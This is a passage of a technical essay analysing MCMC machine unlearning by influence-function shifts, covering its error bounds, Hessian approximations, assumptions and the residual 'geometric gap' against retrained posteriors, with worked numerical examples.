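At $\tau=0$ the second part of the bracket disappears and the samples are still in their original positions, so one can compute everything from the existing model. Fu and colleagues call the slope at this point the MCMC influence function:

$$\mathcal I(S')=-\Big(\mathbb E\,\nabla^2_\theta\log p(\theta,S)\Big)^{-1}\sum_{z\in S'}\mathbb E\,\nabla_\theta\log p(z\mid\theta)$$

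Following the tangent from $\tau=0$ to $\tau=-1$ gives $\hat\delta(-1)\approx-\mathcal I(S')$. The algorithm therefore replaces every sample $\theta_i$ with

$$\theta_i'=\theta_i-\mathcal I(S')$$

The true path may curve away from its tangent, and the paper's theorems bound the resulting error.

### The gradient and the Hessian

The sum in the formula contains one gradient for each deleted example. Each one points in the direction that most increases the example's log-likelihood, averaged over the posterior. In the measurement example, the gradient for a measurement $z$ is $z-\theta$, which averages to $z$ because the posterior is centred on 0. The faulty batch therefore contributes 200, while a batch of 100 ordinary measurements with an average of 0.1 would contribute 10.

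The negative Hessian measures how sharply the log-posterior falls away from its peak. Multiplying the gradient by the inverse of the negative Hessian gives a distance, much as dividing a force by a spring's stiffness does. In the example, the negative Hessian is 1000, because each of the 1000 measurements contributes 1 and the flat prior contributes nothing. With many parameters, the inverse also accounts for correlations between them, so deleting a data point can move parameters that do not directly affect that point's likelihood.

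Averaging over the posterior has a useful consequence for the Hessian. At a single point of a neural network's loss surface, the curvature can be negative in some directions. But if the posterior density is smooth and falls to zero at the edges of the parameter space, integration by parts gives

$$\mathbb E\big[-\nabla^2\log p(\theta\mid S)\big]=\mathbb E\big[\nabla\log p(\theta\mid S)\,\nabla\log p(\theta\mid S)^{T}\big]$$

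The right-hand side averages squared slopes, so it cannot be negative in any direction. But the identity holds only for an average over the true posterior. Fu and colleagues used five draws, and an average over so few can still give negative curvature.

Five samples may be enough to estimate the gradient. In the measurement example, the average of five independent samples typically differs from the posterior mean by 0.014. This changes the gradient by about 1.4 and the shift by only 0.0014.

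### From single models to distributions

Influence functions originated in robust statistics. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, used them to find the training examples most responsible for a neural network's prediction. Their model has one parameter vector $\hat\theta$, which minimises the average loss over $n$ examples. If one example's loss $L(z,\theta)$ gets a small extra weight, the minimiser moves at the rate

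$$-H^{-1}\,\nabla_\theta L(z,\hat\theta)$$

where $H$ is the Hessian of the average loss. Deleting the example corresponds to an extra weight of $-1/n$. The MCMC influence function has the same form, with posterior averages in place of values at $\hat\theta$. If the posterior were so narrow that all its samples coincided, the two formulas would agree.

Guo and colleagues' certified removal used a closely related one-step correction to delete data from linear classifiers. One cannot apply such a correction directly to each MCMC sample, because its derivation starts from a point where the gradient is zero. A trained classifier is approximately at such a point, but a random draw from a posterior generally is not. Fu and colleagues solve this by treating the shift $\delta$ as the parameter, since $\delta=0$ minimises the objective before deletion.

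Fu and colleagues had already put this argument in a more general form in their 2021 paper. They described a distribution by a set of parameters $\gamma$ and assumed that inference minimises an "energy function".

$$F(\gamma,S)=\sum_{i=1}^{N}h(\gamma,z_i)+f(\gamma)$$

with one term for each example and one for the prior. Any inference method with an energy of this form allows the same use of $\tau$, and the update subtracts $d\hat\gamma/d\tau$ at $\tau=0$ from the learned $\gamma$. For variational inference, $\gamma$ contains the parameters of the fitted distribution, so the update can change its spread as well as its location. MCMC has no such parameters. For it, the 2021 paper constructed an energy function in which $\gamma$ is the shift, there called a "drift", and this gives the same influence function as the 2022 paper.

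The influence of a group of examples is the sum of their separate influences, because the gradients add up and the Hessian is the same for all of them. This makes it easy to delete a whole group at once. Using the same Hessian also means that the formula leaves out how the curvature changes when the examples are removed.

### Why the shift falls short

In the measurement example, the gradient is 200 and the Hessian of all the data gives a stiffness of 1000. The influence function is therefore 200/1000 = 0.2, and the algorithm moves the mean from 0 to −0.2. The retained-data posterior has its mean at −0.2222, so the shift covers 90% of the distance. The remaining gap of 0.0222 is two thirds of a standard deviation of the retained-data posterior, and it accounts for nearly all of the 0.22 nats of KL divergence left after the shift.

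The exact path shows where the error comes from. Setting the gradient of $F_\tau$ to zero gives

$$\hat\delta(\tau)=\frac{200\,\tau}{1000+100\,\tau}$$

The denominator is the stiffness, which falls from 1000 to 900 as the deleted measurements lose weight. The slope rises from 0.2 to 0.247 along the path, but the algorithm uses the initial slope throughout, so its shift is too small. For an average of Gaussian measurements, the relative shortfall is $m/N$, which is 0.1% if one of 1000 measurements is deleted and 50% if 500 are.

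Using the Hessian of the retained data corrects this. The gradient is still 200, the stiffness is 900, and the shift is $-200/900=-0.2222$, exactly the right value. In general the corrected shift is

$$\delta=\Big(\mathbb E\,\nabla^2_\theta\log p(\theta,S\setminus S')\Big)^{-1}\sum_{z\in S'}\mathbb E\,\nabla_\theta\log p(z\mid\theta)$$

This is one step of Newton's method, which fits a parabola to the objective and moves to the parabola's minimum. The objective in the example is already a parabola, so one step reaches its minimum. For a neural network, the step would be another approximation. The identity that rules out negative curvature also no longer applies, because the average still runs over the full-data posterior while the Hessian leaves out part of the data.

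The same shortfall occurs in ordinary models. Rubinstein and Hopkins (2025), in *On the Accuracy of Newton Step and Influence Function Data Attributions*, note that influence functions often get the pattern of changes right but substantially underestimate their size, especially with many parameters. They analysed logistic regression with $d$ Gaussian features and random deletions, assuming that $m$ and $d$ are both far below $\sqrt N$. The error of the Newton step is then of order $md/N^2$, while the distance between the Newton step and the influence-function estimate is of order

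$$\frac{m^{3/2}d^{1/2}+m^{1/2}d^{3/2}}{N^2}$$

If one example is removed from a model with 100 parameters, the second quantity is about ten times the first, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. A Newton step would then eliminate almost all of the influence function's error.

Fu and colleagues' algorithm never stores an inverse Hessian, so the arguments for keeping the full-data Hessian matter much less for it. The usual argument is that keeping the full-data Hessian saves computation, because one inverse serves for any number of deletion requests, whereas the Newton step needs a new inverse for each deleted set. *Rescaled Influence Functions* (2025) adds that the Newton step loses additivity, so a group's influence is no longer the sum of its members' influences. Both arguments are strong when the task is to compare the effects of thousands of possible deletions.

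### Approximating the inverse

Forming and inverting the Hessian for a model with $p$ parameters and $n$ training examples takes on the order of $np^2+p^3$ operations, as Koh and Liang point out. With a million parameters, the Hessian has $10^{12}$ entries, which take up about four terabytes at standard precision. But the influence function requires only the product $H^{-1}v$, where $v$ is the gradient on the deleted data and $H$ is now the Hessian of the summed loss.

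Fu and colleagues build this product from Hessian-vector products $Hv$. To compute one, take the gradient of the loss, form its dot product with $v$, and differentiate the resulting number. The answer is $Hv$, at a cost similar to that of an ordinary gradient, and the full matrix never appears. If $H$ is positive definite with no eigenvalue above 1, its inverse is the sum of the powers of $I-H$, which leads to the recursion

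$$u_0=v,\qquad u_j=v+(I-H)\,u_{j-1}$$

The vectors $u_j$ approach $H^{-1}v$. In practice, the eigenvalues of a Hessian are usually far above 1, so the algorithm replaces $H$ with $cH$ for a small constant $c$ and multiplies the final result by $c$.

Each step can estimate $H$ from a random batch of data. *Revisiting inverse Hessian vector products for calculating influence functions* (2024) calls this stochastic scheme LiSSA and contrasts it with the traditional conjugate gradient method, which finds $H^{-1}v$ by minimising $\tfrac12t^{T}Ht-v^{T}t$ over $t$. In its standard form, the conjugate gradient method goes through the whole dataset at every iteration. Koh and Liang found the stochastic version much faster. On 55,000 images of handwritten digits, 10 repeats of 5000 single-image steps gave accurate results.

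Fu and colleagues used far fewer steps. To remove data from a Gaussian mixture model, which describes points as belonging to several clusters, they deleted four points at a time with 32 recursions and $c=1/N'$, where $N'$ is the number of points remaining. Stopping the recursion early makes the shift too small. In a direction where the Hessian has eigenvalue $\lambda$, $j$ recursions recover a fraction

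$$1-(1-c\lambda)^{j+1}$$

of the correct value. If each of the four clusters holds about a quarter of the points, $c\lambda$ is about 0.25 for a cluster's centre, and 32 recursions recover more than 99.9%.

Neural networks are harder because their curvature varies widely between directions. The constant $c$ must be small enough for the steepest direction, or the recursion diverges, but a small $c$ slows progress in flatter directions. In the 2021 paper, Fu and colleagues used 64 recursions and $c=0.005/N'$ for a Bayesian neural network trained with Langevin dynamics. These settings recover about 95% of the shift in a direction with an average curvature of 9 per example, 28% with a curvature of 1, and only 3% with a curvature of 0.1. This shortfall adds to the one caused by using the full-data Hessian, and changing which data enter the Hessian would not remove it.

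The published code also differs from the formula. Fu, He and Tao, in *mcmc unlearning*, instruct users to delete data in batches and to supply a sampler that draws from the "current remaining set". The code that Fu, He and colleagues released with the 2021 framework includes the same instruction. So the recursion estimates a Hessian that leaves out data from earlier batches, whereas the formula for $\mathcal I(S')$ uses all $N$ examples. This change adds no computation, since the recursion restarts for every batch anyway.

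Suppose the faulty measurements are deleted in ten batches of ten, each with an average of 2, and the algorithm recomputes the gradient after every move. If the remaining set excludes the batch being deleted, every step is exact and the mean ends at −0.2222. If the set still includes that batch, the mean ends at −0.2198, and the shortfall drops from 10% to about 1%. The undershoot in the worked example therefore comes from applying the formula once to the whole deleted set, and a careful implementation can avoid most of it.

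### Estimating the shift without a Hessian

One can also estimate the effect of a deletion directly from posterior samples. Ohkubo and Iba (2026), in *PosCoSeA*, start from a known identity: if one changes the weight of an example, the posterior mean changes at a rate equal to the posterior covariance between the parameter and that example's log-likelihood. To first order, deleting $S'$ therefore changes the mean by

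$$-\sum_{z\in S'}\mathrm{Cov}_{\theta\sim p_S}\big(\theta,\ \log p(z\mid\theta)\big)$$

Samples from a single MCMC run are enough to estimate this. In the measurement example, each covariance is $z$ times the posterior variance of 0.001, so the total change is $-200\times0.001=-0.2$. This matches the earlier result, even though the calculation uses no Hessian. The error must therefore come from the first-order approximation, which treats the effect of removing weight as constant, and not from difficulty inverting a matrix.

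This covariance formula and the MCMC influence function agree exactly for any Gaussian posterior. They can differ for other posteriors because the covariance formula tracks the change in the posterior mean, while Fu and colleagues use the shift that gives the smallest KL divergence.

A method that avoids inverting the Hessian is attractive for neural networks, where many parameter changes leave the loss almost unchanged. Kreer, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution*, argue that these networks' Hessians have no inverse, so the classical influence function is not well defined. They estimate the covariance with Langevin sampling around a trained network, and their method matched the best classical approximations at predicting the results of retraining. However, the usual convergence guarantees for Langevin sampling may fail on such loss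 surfaces.

The covariance estimate is also noisier in the measurement example. Its typical error is about 0.009 with 1000 independent posterior samples, compared with 0.0014 for the influence function with five draws. The influence function's error is smaller because the Hessian in this example is a known constant, so only the gradient needs estimating.

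## What does the guarantee prove, and under which assumptions?

The algorithm moves every sample by $-\mathcal I(S')$, which approximates the best shift. Fu and colleagues prove one theorem about the error in this shift and another that converts the error into a KL divergence, measured in nats.

Let $\delta^*$ be a local minimiser of the KL divergence in the shift problem, meaning a shift that no nearby shift improves on. Theorem 1 states that

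$$\delta^*=-\mathcal I(S')+O\!\left(\frac{m^2}{N^2}\right)$$

The $O$ stands for an error of at most some constant times $m^2/N^2$, where the constant does not depend on $m$ or $N$. Theorem 2 states that the algorithm performs ε-knowledge removal with

$$\varepsilon=\mathrm{KL}\big(p_S(\cdot-\delta^*)\,\big\|\,p_{S\setminus S'}\big)+O\!\left(\frac{m^4}{N^3}\right)$$

The first term is the geometric gap, the divergence that remains after the best nearby shift. The second is the remainder term, the error from approximating that shift.

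Theorem 2 does not bound the first term. If the best nearby shift were no shift at all, the first term would be the entire divergence from before unlearning, and the theorem would still hold. So it guarantees that the algorithm does nearly as well as the best nearby shift, however good or bad that is. Fu and colleagues' 2021 paper gave an explicit ε for Gaussian posteriors. One part measured the error in the centre, and two others compared the curvatures of the two posteriors and remained even when the centre was exactly right. The 2022 theorem covers more kinds of posterior but gives no explicit formula for ε.

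### Bounding the error in the shift

The algorithm extrapolates the path $\hat\delta(\tau)$ from its initial slope, or velocity. By Taylor's theorem, the error is at most half the largest acceleration along the path, so the task is to bound that acceleration.

Four constants describe the average loss on a single example near $\delta=0$. Its gradient is at most $L_1$, its curvature is between $\mu$ and $L_2$, and its curvature changes at a rate of at most $L_3$. The velocity is the inverse Hessian times the gradient of the deleted data. At least $N-m$ examples keep their full weight, so the Hessian is at least $(N-m)\mu$ in every direction. The gradient is at most $mL_1$. The speed is therefore at most

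$$\frac{mL_1}{(N-m)\mu}$$

which is of order $m/N$ as long as most of the data remain.

Differentiating the zero-gradient condition a second time gives the acceleration, which has two sources. First, the curvature of the loss changes as the parameters shift, which contributes at most about $NL_3$ times the squared speed. Second, reducing the weight of the deleted examples removes their curvature from the loss, which contributes at most $2mL_2$ times the speed. After division by the Hessian, both contributions are of order $m^2/N^2$.

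In the measurement example the curvature is the same everywhere, so the first source is zero and the second accounts for the whole error. If the full data average 0 and the deleted data average $\bar z$, the error is exactly

$$\frac{m^2\,\bar z}{N(N-m)}$$

For the faulty batch this is 0.0222, the shortfall found earlier.

### From the shift to nats

Write $D(\delta)$ for the KL divergence after a shift $\delta$, and $e$ for the error in the algorithm's shift. Theorem 2 comes from expanding $D$ around its minimiser:

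$$D(\delta^*+e)=D(\delta^*)+\nabla D(\delta^*)^{T}e+\tfrac12\,e^{T}\,\nabla^2D(\xi)\,e$$

where $\xi$ is some point between the two shifts. The gradient of $D$ is zero at a minimiser, so the middle term vanishes. The Hessian in the last term adds up the curvatures of the retained data and the prior, so it is of order $N$. The error is of order $m^2/N^2$ and enters squared, which gives $N\times m^4/N^4=m^4/N^3$. The paper's version of this expansion omits the factor of one half and has a wrong sign in one line, but neither slip changes the order.

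### How large is the remainder?

Fu and colleagues give no value for the constant in front of $m^4/N^3$, so the figures below are calculations from their formula and do not appear in the paper. For the measurement example, the remainder is exactly

$$\frac{m^4}{N^3}\cdot\frac{\bar z^{\,2}}{2(1-m/N)}$$

With $m=100$, $N=1000$ and $\bar z=2$, this is $0.1\times2.22=0.22$ nats. The first term is 0.0027 nats, so the supposed correction is about 80 times larger than the term it corrects.

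The order $m^4/N^3$ shrinks as $N$ grows if $m$ stays fixed, but deleting a fixed fraction $\rho$ of the data makes it $\rho^4N$, which grows with the dataset. With a million measurements, of which the same tenth are faulty, the remainder would be 222 nats. The shift still falls short by 10%, but the posterior is about 32 times narrower, so the same distance amounts to many more standard deviations. To keep $m^4/N^3$ small, $m$ must be well below $N^{3/4}$, which is about 180 when $N=1000$ and 3300 when $N=50{,}000$.

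The deletions in the paper's own experiments are not small by this standard:

| Data | Deleted ($m$) | Total ($N$) | $m^4/N^3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measurement example | 100 | 1000 | 0.1 |
| CIFAR-10 images | 3000 | 50,000 | 0.65 |
| CIFAR-10 images | 5000 | 50,000 | 5 |
| Points in a Gaussian mixture | 800 | 2000 | 51 |

These values still need to be multiplied by the unknown constant. If that constant were 1, a remainder of 5 nats could let an attacker tell the processed model from the retrained one more than 99% of the time.

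Random deletions leave a smaller remainder than these orders suggest, because their gradients partly cancel. The average of a hundred ordinary measurements is typically about 0.1 from the true value, and for $\bar z=0.1$ the remainder is only 0.0006 nats. For $m$ such measurements, $\bar z^{\,2}$ is typically about $1/m$, so the remainder is of order $m^3/N^3$ and does not grow with $N$ when a fixed fraction is deleted. Rubinstein and Hopkins found a similar pattern in logistic regression. When $m$ is large compared with the number of parameters, the gap between the influence-function estimate and the Newton step grows as $m^2$ for the worst choice of deleted set but only as $m^{3/2}$ for a random one. The CIFAR-10 deletions fall between the random and worst cases, since they were random images from a single class and their gradients probably pointed in similar directions.

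The constant can also be very large. Tracking it through the proof gives a bound that scales at least as $1/\mu^4$, so if the curvature in the flattest direction is ten times smaller, the bound is at least 10,000 times larger. The constant also depends on the number of parameters. *Rescaled Influence Functions* tested logistic regression on 512 features and found that the influence function was accurate when the examples far outnumbered the features, but became less accurate as the dataset shrank, with the same features and kind of model.

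### Exact samples

Both theorems assume that MCMC has sampled the posterior exactly, an assumption Fu and colleagues say they make to simplify the analysis. But ε-knowledge removal compares the distributions that inference produces, whereas the theorems compare true posteriors, so the guarantee does not cover any sampling error.

Langevin sampling with a fixed step size settles on a biased distribution instead of the true posterior, partly because the steps are finite and partly because small batches give noisy gradients (*Robust Stochastic Gradient Posterior Sampling with Lattice Based Discretisation*, 2026). In the measurement example, the noisy gradients can leave a trace of the deleted data. The faulty measurements make the batch averages vary more, so with batches of 10 measurements and a step size of 0.0001, samples from the full data have a variance of about 0.0047. Retraining without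 them at the same settings gives 0.0034. Even if a shift aligned the two centres perfectly, the KL divergence would be about 0.028 nats, ten times the value for the exact posteriors.

Fu and colleagues used decreasing step sizes, which remove this bias in the limit, but their runs were short. They trained their CIFAR-10 networks for 20,000 steps and added noise only in the last 15,000. If the loss were quadratic, these step sizes would give less than half the correct variance in any direction with an average curvature of 0.1 per example.

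For neural networks there may be no guarantee of convergence even in the limit. *From Global to Local* (Hitchcock and Hoogland, 2025) reviewed the existing convergence proofs for Langevin samplers and found that they restrict how fast the gradient of the log-posterior can grow. Even a deep linear network, which has no nonlinear activations, breaks this restriction. With $k$ layers its loss is a polynomial of degree $2k$, so for two or more layers the gradient grows faster than linearly and the basic full-gradient sampler can diverge. The paper also found that, in models with up to about 100 million parameters, samplers can recover useful information about the posterior close to a trained network. This is encouraging for local uses, but the theorems need the whole distribution.

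### Smoothness

Assumption 1 bounds the gradients of the prior and of each example's average loss, and Assumption 2 bounds their curvature and how fast it changes. The measurement example violates Assumption 1, because the gradient of a quadratic loss is unbounded over all possible shifts. The proof still holds, because it uses the bound only for the deleted data and only along the path, which stays close to zero.

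The proof also assumes that averaging over the posterior and differentiating can happen in either order, which can fail when the loss has kinks. Fu and colleagues suggest a Laplace prior as one way to satisfy Assumption 1, but its log-density is $-|\theta|$ plus a constant, which has a kink at zero and no curvature anywhere else. Averaging the curvature over samples therefore gives zero. Yet the average $\mathbb E|\theta+\delta|$ is a curved function of $\delta$, because a shift moves some samples across the kink. In one dimension, its second derivative is twice the posterior density at $-\delta$. The activation functions of the networks in the paper's experiments have similar kinks, so the computed influence function may leave out some of the curvature that the theorem includes.

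### Curvature

Assumption 3 requires strong convexity, which means that the curvature is at least $\mu$ in every direction. It applies to the prior and, separately, to the average loss on every possible example near $\delta=0$. That is far too much to ask, and logistic regression shows why. One example with features $x$ has the Hessian

$$\beta\,xx^{T},\qquad \beta=\hat y(1-\hat y)$$

where $\hat y$ is the predicted probability. This matrix has rank one. A change in the parameters perpendicular to $x$ leaves the prediction for this example as it was, so the loss is completely flat in that direction. Averaging over the posterior changes $\beta$ but not $x$. With two or more parameters, then, every single example violates the assumption.

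The proof does not actually need it. The objective along the path is a weighted average of the full and retained objectives:

$$F_\tau(\delta)=(1+\tau)\,F(\delta,S)+(-\tau)\,F(\delta,S\setminus S')$$

Since $\tau$ runs from 0 to −1, both weights are between 0 and 1. If both objectives have curvature of order $N$ in every direction, so does every mixture of them, and the bounds on speed and acceleration still hold. For logistic regression, this requires the features of the retained examples to cover all directions, a reasonable assumption when the examples far outnumber the parameters. The measurement example also needs this weaker condition, because its flat prior has no curvature.

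The condition only has to hold near $\delta=0$, which is an advantage. Rubinstein and Hopkins point out that earlier guarantees for influence functions assumed strong convexity at all parameter values. Logistic regression doesn't satisfy that assumption, because $\beta$ shrinks exponentially as predictions become more confident. Regularization, which adds a penalty for large parameters, restores some curvature, but the earlier bounds become too weak to be useful with the small penalties people use in practice.

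Even the weaker condition can fail, for example when a spam filter has a parameter for a word that occurs only in the deleted emails. The retained emails give no information about that parameter, so after deletion only the prior supplies curvature in its direction. The prior's contribution does not grow with $N$, so the rate $m^2/N^2$ no longer holds. The flat directions of neural networks raise the same problem, although the prior and averaging over the posterior can both restore some curvature. In the paper's CIFAR-10 experiments, the prior had a standard deviation of 0.1, which gives a total curvature of 100, or 0.002 for each of the 50,000 examples. If a direction had no other curvature, $1/\mu^4$ would be about $6\times10^{10}$. The actual remainder might be far smaller, but that would not follow from the theorem.

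### Why "local" matters

Assumption 4 is that for every $\tau$ the objective has a minimiser in a small neighbourhood of $\delta=0$. This partly assumes what needs to be proved, that deletion does not move the posterior far. Rubinstein and Hopkins make a similar criticism of earlier work on ordinary models and offer a condition that one can check without retraining. Suppose that after a Newton step on the retained loss, the remaining gradient is at most $C_h$ and the curvature is at least $1/C_{op}$ everywhere within a distance $r$ of the new point. Moving away from that point, the slope due to the curvature overtakes the remaining gradient at a distance of $C_hC_{op}$, and the loss rises from there. If $C_hC_{op}$ is less than $r$, a minimiser must therefore lie within $C_hC_{op}$ of the point. The same reasoning would apply to the shift problem, with $\delta$ as the parameter and a Newton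 step in place of the influence function.

Fu and colleagues' minimiser is also only local unless the loss is convex everywhere. Their 2021 paper claimed to approximate the global minimiser, assuming that the objective was strongly convex over its whole domain. The 2022 version assumes convexity only near $\delta=0$, so it claims only a local minimiser. If the assumptions fail, the 2021 paper says that the method can be seen as finding a critical point, where the gradient is zero. Such a point could also be a saddle point or a maximum.

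The difference matters when the posterior has several separate peaks, or modes. Suppose the full-data posterior has nearly all its mass in a narrow peak at $\theta=1$ and one millionth of it in an equally narrow peak at $\theta=-1$. After deletion, 99% of the mass is at −1 and 1% at 1. Deleting 100 examples could cause this reversal if each were only about 1.2 times as likely at $\theta=1$ as at $\theta=-1$. Neither peak has moved, so the best nearby shift is zero, which leaves a KL divergence of $\ln(1/0.01)=4.6$ nats. A shift of −2 would move the large peak to −1 and leave only 0.01 nats, but the algorithm would not find it, because it starts at zero and follows the local slope. Theorem 2 would still hold, with 4.6 nats as its first term.

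### After the first deletion

In their experiments, Fu and colleagues removed 5000 images in 79 batches of up to 64. The theorems cover only the first batch. They assume samples from the exact posterior of the current dataset, because otherwise $\delta=0$ is not the minimiser from which the path starts. After one shift, the samples no longer meet this assumption, because they have slightly the wrong centre and the wrong spread.

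Deleting data in batches greatly reduces the remainder, a benefit the theorems do not capture. A batch of $b$ examples adds an error of order $b^2/N^2$ to the shift. If these errors add up over $m/b$ batches, the total is of order $mb/N^2$ and the remainder is of order $m^2b^2/N^3$. For the 5000 images, this is 0.0008, compared with 5 when all are deleted at once. In the measurement example, ten batches of ten reduce the remainder from 0.22 to 0.0027 nats, even if the Hessian still includes the batch being deleted.

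But the influence function never corrects an existing error in the centre. It uses only the gradient of the batch being deleted, assuming that the gradients of all the current data sum to zero, which is false if the centre is already wrong. In the measurement example, an existing error grows by a factor of about $N/(N-m)$ over the whole sequence, which is 1.11 after 100 deletions and 2 after 500. A Newton step that uses the gradient of all the retained data would remove this error completely in this example, and most of it in many others.

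*Error Accumulation in Second-Order Sequential Machine Unlearning* (Shang, Zou and colleagues, 2026) works out how many Newton steps each deletion needs. It studies regularized convex models in which the number of parameters grows in proportion to the number of examples, and up to a fixed fraction of the examples are deleted one by one. The method adds Gaussian noise to each model before publishing it. If the developer keeps a private copy without noise, one Newton step per deletion is enough to certify each published model separately, and two are enough to certify the whole sequence together. If the developer keeps only the noisy published model, these numbers rise to two and three respectively, because each update must also correct the noise from the previous one. In an experiment with 1200 examples and 300 deletions, the model's distance from the retrained model just before the last update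 was on average about 3300 times the tolerance. The first Newton step reduced this to 139 times the tolerance, and the final result was well within it.

For a long sequence of deletion requests, ε-knowledge removal compares the model with one that never saw any of the deleted data. Benarroch, Atif and Cappé (2026), in *Counterfactual Certification for Sequential Unlearning with Long-Run Performance Guarantees*, note that with this comparison the required noise or computation grows with the number of requests. For each deleted group in turn, they instead compare the model with what the same procedure would have produced if that group had never been in the training set and all the earlier deletions had happened as they did. The loss of performance then stays bounded for smooth, strongly convex objectives, however many requests arrive.

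This comparison is more lenient because most of the inherited error appears on both sides. In the measurement example with ten batches, the final centre is 0.0024 away from the retrained one, but only 0.0002 away from where the procedure would have ended if the tenth batch had never existed. However, the separate certificates do not combine into a guarantee for all the deleted data together, and they are valid only if the requests are independent. If the faulty instrument produced all ten batches, discovering the fault would trigger all ten deletions, so the comparison would no longer be appropriate.

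### A bound on test performance

The third theorem concerns how well the processed model predicts new data. It uses PAC-Bayesian theory, which bounds the average loss of a randomly drawn model by its loss on the training data plus a penalty for how far its distribution is from a fixed reference distribution. Fu and colleagues choose a Laplace distribution as the reference. With probability at least $1-\alpha$ over the choice of training data, the theorem states that

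$$\mathcal R\le\hat{\mathcal R}_S+\sqrt{\frac{\mathbb E_{p_S}\big[\log p_S(\theta)+\|\theta\|_1\big]+\|\mathcal I(S')\|_1+\log2+\log\frac1\alpha+\log N+2}{2N-1}}$$

Here $\mathcal R$ is the processed model's expected loss on new data, on a scale from 0 to 1, and $\hat{\mathcal R}_S$ is its average loss on the training set. For $d$ parameters, $\log2$ should be $d\log2$, because each coordinate of the Laplace distribution contributes one $\log2$. Unlearning adds only the size of the shift, $\|\mathcal I(S')\|_1$, which is of order $m/N$. The authors conclude that unlearning raises the bound by at most the order of $\sqrt m/N$, or about 0.001 for removing 5,000 of 50,000 images.

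The guarantee is not evidence of removal, because its proof never uses the fact that $\mathcal I(S')$ is an influence function. Any other shift would satisfy the same inequality, with its own size in the formula. The penalty is smallest for a shift of zero, which removes nothing. The training loss $\hat{\mathcal R}_S$ also covers all of $S$, including the deleted data. Successful removal usually makes the model predict those examples worse, which raises the bound. The paper's estimate of the increase leaves this effect out.

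The theorem also provides little information about performance when the network is large. The CIFAR-10 network has at least 700,000 parameters. Even if its posterior were as wide as its prior, the square root would be more than 3, although the loss can never exceed 1.

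## Why can a shift not reproduce the retrained posterior?

Fu and colleagues accept that the geometric gap, the divergence left after the best nearby shift, will not be zero. In two remarks they attribute it to an "inherent geometric difference" between the full-data and retained-data posteriors. Unless a source is named, the formulas and figures below for the size of the gap are derived from the paper's definitions.

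### What a shift leaves unchanged

Exact deletion by division reweights the distribution without moving any samples. A shift moves the whole distribution and reweights nothing.

Shifting a Gaussian posterior changes its log-density by a linear function of $\theta$, while deleting data subtracts that data's log-likelihood from the log-density. A shift can therefore reproduce deletion only if the log-likelihood of the deleted data is linear in $\theta$. In the measurement example, that log-likelihood is a parabola, $-50(\theta-2)^2$, and a shift can match its slope but not its curvature.

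A shift also preserves the correlations between parameters, the skewness and the share of probability in each peak. If deletion should change any of these, some divergence will remain. Montcho and colleagues measure the error of approximate deletion as the KL divergence left by the best distribution in a restricted family. Here the family is all shifted copies of the full-data posterior, and the geometric gap is this error.

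### The gap for Gaussian posteriors

Suppose that both posteriors are Gaussian with $d$ parameters, and that every example contributes equally to the precision, which is the inverse of the variance. Let $r=m/N$ be the deleted fraction. Deletion should then multiply the precision by $1-r$ in every direction. The best shift aligns the two centres, so the distance term in the KL formula vanishes and only the terms for the spread remain:

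$$\text{gap}=\frac d2\big(-\ln(1-r)-r\big)\approx\frac{d\,r^2}{4}$$

For $r=0.1$ and one parameter this is 0.0027 nats, the value from the measurement example. The processed posterior is too narrow because its width is still based on 1000 measurements when only 900 remain. The error is small in this case, since an interval that holds 95% of the processed posterior's probability holds 93.7% of the retained-data posterior's. If half of the measurements were deleted, the interval would hold 83% of the retained-data posterior's probability.

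The gap doesn't depend on the values of the deleted measurements, and it doesn't shrink as $N$ grows with the deleted fraction fixed. Deleting in batches doesn't shrink it either, because a sequence of shifts adds up to a single shift.

But the gap grows with the number of parameters. If the model had a million parameters and each of the 1000 examples contained one independent measurement of each parameter, the gap would be about 2,700 nats. An attacker who knew the retained-data posterior could then recognise a processed model from a single sample, by measuring the sample's squared distance from that posterior's centre in units of its variance. This averages 1,000,000 for a retrained model, with a standard deviation of about 1,400, and 900,000 for a processed one.

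In this model the attacker would learn very little about the deleted data, since the spread depends only on the number of measurements. In linear regression the attacker could learn more. Deleting a single example with features $x$ leaves the processed posterior's precision too large by $xx^T$ divided by the noise variance. Someone with the retained data and enough samples from the processed posterior could subtract the correct precision and recover $x$ up to its sign. The best shift does completely remove the example's outcome $y$, because $y$ affects only the centre.

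### When the gap matters more than the remainder

The remainder term comes from the approximate shift, which for Gaussian posteriors of this kind covers a fraction $1-r$ of the distance between the centres. Let $s$ be that distance in standard deviations of the retained-data posterior, where $s^2$ is the sum of the squared distances in each direction. The remainder is then $r^2s^2/2$, which is larger than $dr^2/4$ when $s^2$ exceeds roughly $d/2$, whatever fraction is deleted.

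The faulty batch in the measurement example has $s^2=44$ and $d=1$, so the remainder is much larger than the gap. If the model had other parameters that the faulty values did not displace, the gap would exceed the remainder at 83 parameters. For a random deletion, $s^2$ averages only $dr$, and the gap is always larger than the average remainder.

| Deleting 100 of 1000 examples | KL before (nats) | After the best shift | After the approximate shift |
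|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty batch, one parameter | 22.22 | 0.0027 | 0.22 |
| Random batch, one parameter | 0.0527 | 0.0027 | 0.0032 |
| Random batch, a million parameters | 52,700 | 2,700 | 3,200 |

The figures for random batches are averages over the possible deletions. Shifting removes about 94% of the divergence for these batches, but with a million parameters, the remaining 6% is still far too much to hide the deletion. Keeping the gap below 0.01 nats would require $r$ below 0.0002, which allows the deletion of ten examples out of 50,000.

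Shifting is best suited to deleting a single ordinary example. *Perturbative adaptive importance sampling for Bayesian LOO cross-validation* (Chang, Su and colleagues, 2024) studies the same operation to estimate how well a model predicts each data point when it is left out. It shows that the KL divergence between the posteriors with and without one point is of order $1/N$ for a well-specified model. That divergence takes the retained-data posterior as its first argument, but the Gaussian formulas give the same order in either direction. The geometric gap is only of order $1/N^2$, so nearly all of the divergence comes from a difference in location.

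### When some directions lose more than others

The formula above assumes that deletion removes the same share of precision in every direction. In general, let $\lambda_i$ be the share of the full-data precision that came from the deleted data in direction $i$. For Gaussian posteriors, the gap is

$$\text{gap}=\frac12\sum_{i=1}^{d}\big(-\ln(1-\lambda_i)-\lambda_i\big)$$

Each term curves upwards as $\lambda_i$ increases, so for a given average share, the gap is smallest when the loss is spread evenly. The earlier formula therefore describes the most favourable case. If the deleted data supplied 99% of the precision in one direction, that direction alone would contribute 1.8 nats, as much as about 675 directions that each lost 10%. This can happen in the spam filter when a word occurs only in the deleted emails. The best shift moves the filter's estimate for that word to the right place but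 leaves its uncertainty as small as before, even though no remaining email contains the word.

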